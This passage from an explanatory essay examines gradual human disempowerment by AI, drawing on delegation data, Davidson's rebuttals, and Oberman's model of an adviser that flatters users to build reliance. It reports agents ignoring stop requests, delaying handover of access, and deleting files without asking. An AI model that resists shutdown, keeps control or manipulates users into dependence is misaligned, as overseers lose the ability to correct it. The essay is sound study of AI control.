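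States need people too, as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and any of these can refuse to cooperate. Governments that live on oil revenue tend to be less answerable to citizens they don't need to tax, an early hint of what happens when states don't need people. Culture's dependence on people has limited how harmful an idea can become, because communities that adopted very destructive ideas tended to fail and the ideas disappeared with them. AI systems that produce and pass on ideas could keep such ideas going without a healthy human community.

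Kulveit and colleagues argue that even a healthy state can create a new weakness when it corrects a failing economy. If AI takes over most jobs, a government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. Citizens would then depend on the government, which would no longer depend on their taxes. Meanwhile, companies that profit from replacing workers could spend some of the money on lobbying and changing public opinion.

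Each AI system in this scenario may do exactly what its principal asked, so making individual systems follow instructions would not prevent the outcome. The argument requires AI that can replace people almost everywhere. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. If people were still needed for some essential work, they would keep some influence.

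### How far delegation has gone

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the amount AI systems spend without supervision. They also suggest measuring how much popular content AI creates and how complex laws have become. National accounts still have no separate line for AI's share, and the most detailed 2026 figures on who decides what cover a few AI companies. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, collected them:

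| Function | What AI systems do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code at Anthropic | Write more than 90% of the code that the company adopts | Write the rest |
| Leading research tasks at Anthropic | Led 26% of AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February | Supervise, correct and approve the results of that 26% |
| Reviewing agents' activity at Anthropic | Flag about 100,000 records a week as possibly harmful | Read about 50 of them |
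| Approving large training runs and releases | Supply some of the evidence | Make the decision |

People first let AI systems carry out tasks, then let them do most of the reviewing, and have so far kept the final decisions. This is similar to what people say they want. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) treated how much work an AI system should do as a separate question from who should decide when the consequences are serious. But someone who makes the final decision may have little left to decide if AI systems chose the options and checked the evidence. For example, Anthropic's monitors flag one or two records in every thousand, and its staff read roughly one in every one to two million.

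People can face pressure to hand over more control even when the agents don't seek it. Anthropic says its Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. Removing that wait would make them five times as fast if nothing else slowed them down. According to Pistillo and colleagues, leading companies expect AI systems to develop their own successors without human involvement between 2027 and 2028.

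AI companies are not typical employers, but their customers also delegate more as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Anthropic's coding agent let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions. It also reports that more experienced users give the agent more freedom, perhaps only because they have learned what it does well. Counting human decisions is also becoming harder. *Who's in Charge?* suggests that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone, so a decision may count as human even when an AI system largely shaped it.

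Agents' behavior also affects how much control the user keeps. *DelegationBench* (2026) tested whether agents check with the user before a step such as permanently deleting a file when they could move it to the trash. Every model asked less often when acting with tools than it said it should when only judging the situation. An agent that doesn't ask makes a decision that nobody knowingly gave it, though this needn't reflect an interest in control, since carrying on also finishes the task sooner.

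### Whether people could respond in time

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson argues that a gradual loss of control would give people time to understand what was going wrong and respond, with help from better AI than exists today. A sudden seizure of power, by AI systems or by a small group of people using them, might not leave that time, so Davidson would work on that danger first.

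Davidson also doubts that AI would end up with the money. If wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are people, and governments can tax anything AI systems earn. Power could become extremely unequal among people without all of them losing it. The few people who run the leading governments and AI companies would have strong reasons to stay in control, and honest AI advisers could help them coordinate. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI (AI that reliably serves human interests) is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

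Davidson also doesn't think handing over decisions is always a loss. People can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and an aligned AI system might achieve what they want better than they could. A patient who lets a surgeon operate gives up control of the operation but gains some control over the illness. If handing decisions to AI works the same way, people may benefit as AI makes a larger share of them.

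Jan Kulveit, a co-author of the paper, argued in the comments that formal ownership can outlast real control. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has almost no say over how the country uses it. Kulveit expects AI systems in large institutions to serve the institution, even against the wishes of the people nominally in charge. Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power unnoticed, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. The monarchy is therefore a poor example of a gradual, peaceful loss of power, but it still shows that someone can keep a title without much power.

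A co-author pointed out that people who lose their savings today can live on their wages, but without wages, a single theft or change in property law could ruin them. Another co-author answered Davidson's point about coordination by suggesting that people might see the loss coming and accept it. Someone might agree to be rich and powerful for a century in exchange for letting an AI system take over afterwards, which would pressure competitors to make similar deals. The second co-author also expects safe AI to perform considerably worse than unsafe AI, so companies might have a solution and not use it.

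Davidson replied that such a deal is bad only if the AI system fails to represent human interests, and wondered why people could never regain control if AI systems weren't seeking power. This reassurance depends on agents giving up control when people want it back. Davidson also accepts that slight, uncoordinated power-seeking by many AI systems could lead to disempowerment, and thinks researchers have studied this too little.

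People may also have less time than the word "gradual" suggests. In the economic model in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), smooth progress in AI can under some conditions wipe out an industry's human-only firms all at once when AI production becomes cheaper. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people may not notice subtle losses of control until they have already given up their authority.

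### An adviser that gains influence by giving advice

An AI system can gain influence without any access. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models one that can only give advice, which the user is free to ignore. In Oberman's example, driving directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them and a year later can't find the way without them.

In the model, the user follows the advice in a fraction ε (epsilon) of decisions. Each piece of advice changes that fraction:

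ε next = (1 − δ) × ε now + η × (1 − ε now)

Here η (eta) is how strongly the advice builds reliance, and δ (delta) is how quickly reliance fades. Growth slows as ε rises, because the user has less independent judgement left to give up.

The adviser's only aim is approval. In each round it can give the most helpful answer, which builds no reliance, or a slightly worse one that builds reliance by flattering or engaging the user. The worse answer earns less approval now, but a user who relies on the adviser rates all its later answers more highly. Whether building reliance increases the adviser's total approval therefore depends on how long the relationship lasts.

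In Oberman's numerical example, an answer that builds reliance earns the adviser 0.1 units less approval and removes 1% of the user's remaining independence. Complete reliance would be worth one extra unit of approval per round, and the adviser values each round at 95% of the one before. The adviser does best by never building reliance if the user's reliance returns to zero after every 15 rounds, but by building some if it returns to zero after every 16. If reliance never resets or fades, the formulas imply that the adviser would build it for 64 rounds and stop when the user followed its advice in about 47% of decisions. If the adviser valued each round at 99% of the one before, it would continue to about 90%.

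The effects of a small bias towards building reliance accumulate in this model, even though the bias itself doesn't grow. If the adviser always builds reliance, ε levels off at η/(η + δ), where δ is the share of reliance that fades each round. With η at 1%, ε levels off at 9% if δ is 10% and at 50% if δ is 1%. If no reliance fades, ε approaches 100%. As with leftover tokens, a small inflow builds up to a large amount when removal is slow.

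Even an influence that stays small can be decisive if people can't undo its effects. In another of Oberman's examples, the adviser keeps recommending a step into a bad situation that nobody can leave. A user who follows the advice only 1% of the time has about a 95% chance of being trapped after 300 rounds. If the user instead had a 10% chance of escaping each round, in the long run they would spend about 91% of the time in the good situation.

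Oberman measures the user's power by what they can be sure of achieving whatever the adviser says. If the adviser can recommend anything the user might have done anyway, relying on it more never increases this guarantee and usually reduces it. That holds even for a kind adviser, because the user would be worse off if it stopped being kind. Davidson could accept this and still prefer the adviser, arguing that good results matter more than a guarantee.

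We can't tell from the model how large the effect is in practice, because its figures are illustrative, it covers only one user and one adviser, and it leaves out users who learn from advice and then make a better plan of their own. It also describes something between delegation and power-seeking. An adviser that flatters users to gain influence has a mild instrumental tendency, but people can come to rely just as much on accurate driving directions, which involve no such tendency.

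### Comparing delegation with the agents' own tendencies

Suppose, using invented figures, that each year people hand over to AI 4% of the important decisions they still make and take back 4% of those they have delegated. AI's share of these decisions then settles at 4/(4 + 4), or 50%.

| What agents add | AI's long-run share of decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| They take 1% more than people hand over | 50.25% |
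| They prevent 1% of attempts to take decisions back | 50.25% |
| They prevent 3.6% of those attempts | 50.9% |
| They prevent half of those attempts | 66.7% |
| They prevent nine tenths of those attempts | 90.9% |

The 3.6% is the highest rate at which agents failed to obey a genuine, signed stop request in any of the three collections of programming jobs described earlier. At that rate, the agents' own tendencies hardly matter compared with the control people hand over voluntarily.

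A tendency of a given strength has the same effect whether it speeds up the handover of control or slows down its return. The return matters more only if agents are more inclined to keep the control they have than to take more, or have more opportunities to keep it. The evidence on inclination is suggestive at best. Agents resisted giving up access in SurvAIval far more often than they took shortcuts in the workplace test, but the two tests differed too much for a fair comparison.

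The argument from opportunity is stronger. When a company delegates a job to an agent, it sets the terms, but taking the job back often requires the agent's help. The agent may be the only source of information on which processes are running, where the files are and what it has agreed with suppliers. Delay was the usual form of resistance in SurvAIval, and an agent in this position can delay the job's return without taking any control it doesn't already have.

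Returning control to people matters most in an emergency. Suppose AI systems make half of all decisions and people try to take back every one of them. If 3.6% of the attempts fail, AI systems keep 1.8% of all decisions. A second round would cut that to about 0.06% if failures were independent, but copies of one model might fail again for the same reason. Even 1.8% could be serious if those decisions included granting and cancelling everyone else's access.

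Delegation can also make an existing tendency more dangerous. An agent that tends to keep access can do little with one old database, but a company might let the same agent review other agents' work or help train their successors. Pistillo and colleagues warn that misaligned agents in these roles could pass their faults on to more capable ones. How much people delegate therefore affects how much harm a slight tendency can do, so the two contributions don't simply add together.

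### Why people may be unable to take control back

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and will never have a realistic way to regain it. Both can happen even if no agent resists.

People may lose the skills they would need to work without AI. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) cites a finding about doctors who used AI for 12 weeks to help them spot adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. When they stopped using it, their detection rate was 21% lower. The paper also models people as learning through practice and forgetting through disuse. In that model, dependence becomes hard to reverse once AI is capable enough, but people keep most of their ability if they do 20% of tasks unaided. The model still needs testing on whole professions, though a company could adopt the 20% rule now at modest cost.

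Competition also makes it harder for companies to take decisions back, since one that does so while its rivals don't may lose customers. Intervening also takes time. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run continued for another two and a half hours.

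Slight power-seeking tendencies would matter most where people are still able and willing to take over a job and mainly need the agent to give up control. If nobody can do the job any more, people would depend just as much on a perfectly obedient agent.

### How to tell the two contributions apart

Counting the decisions AI systems make doesn't show how they came to make them, but records of what principals authorised would help. Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI companies list the decisions they reserve for people and report every case in which an agent made one anyway. They also want companies to disclose how much computing power agents can allocate at their own discretion, which would partly measure the unsupervised spending that Kulveit and colleagues want to track.

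Such records would miss authority that people granted because an agent had encouraged them to rely on it. Oberman's model suggests a way to look for this. A developer could train two advisers that gave equally useful answers, one to win approval in each exchange and the other to win approval over a long relationship. If users came to rely more on the second, the adviser's behavior, and not just the quality of its advice, would have caused the extra reliance.

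The most informative test would be to take control back from the agents. A company could reclaim a random sample of delegated jobs, half from ordinary agents and half from equally capable agents trained to hand work over promptly. Out-of-practice staff would slow the handover in both groups, so the delay common to both would mostly reflect people's dependence on the agents. Any extra delay or leftover access in the ordinary group would measure the effect of the agents' own behaviour. Repeating the trial with completed jobs would rule out the drive to finish a task as an explanation. If ordinary agents still tried to keep access, that would be much better evidence of an instrumental tendency to seek power.
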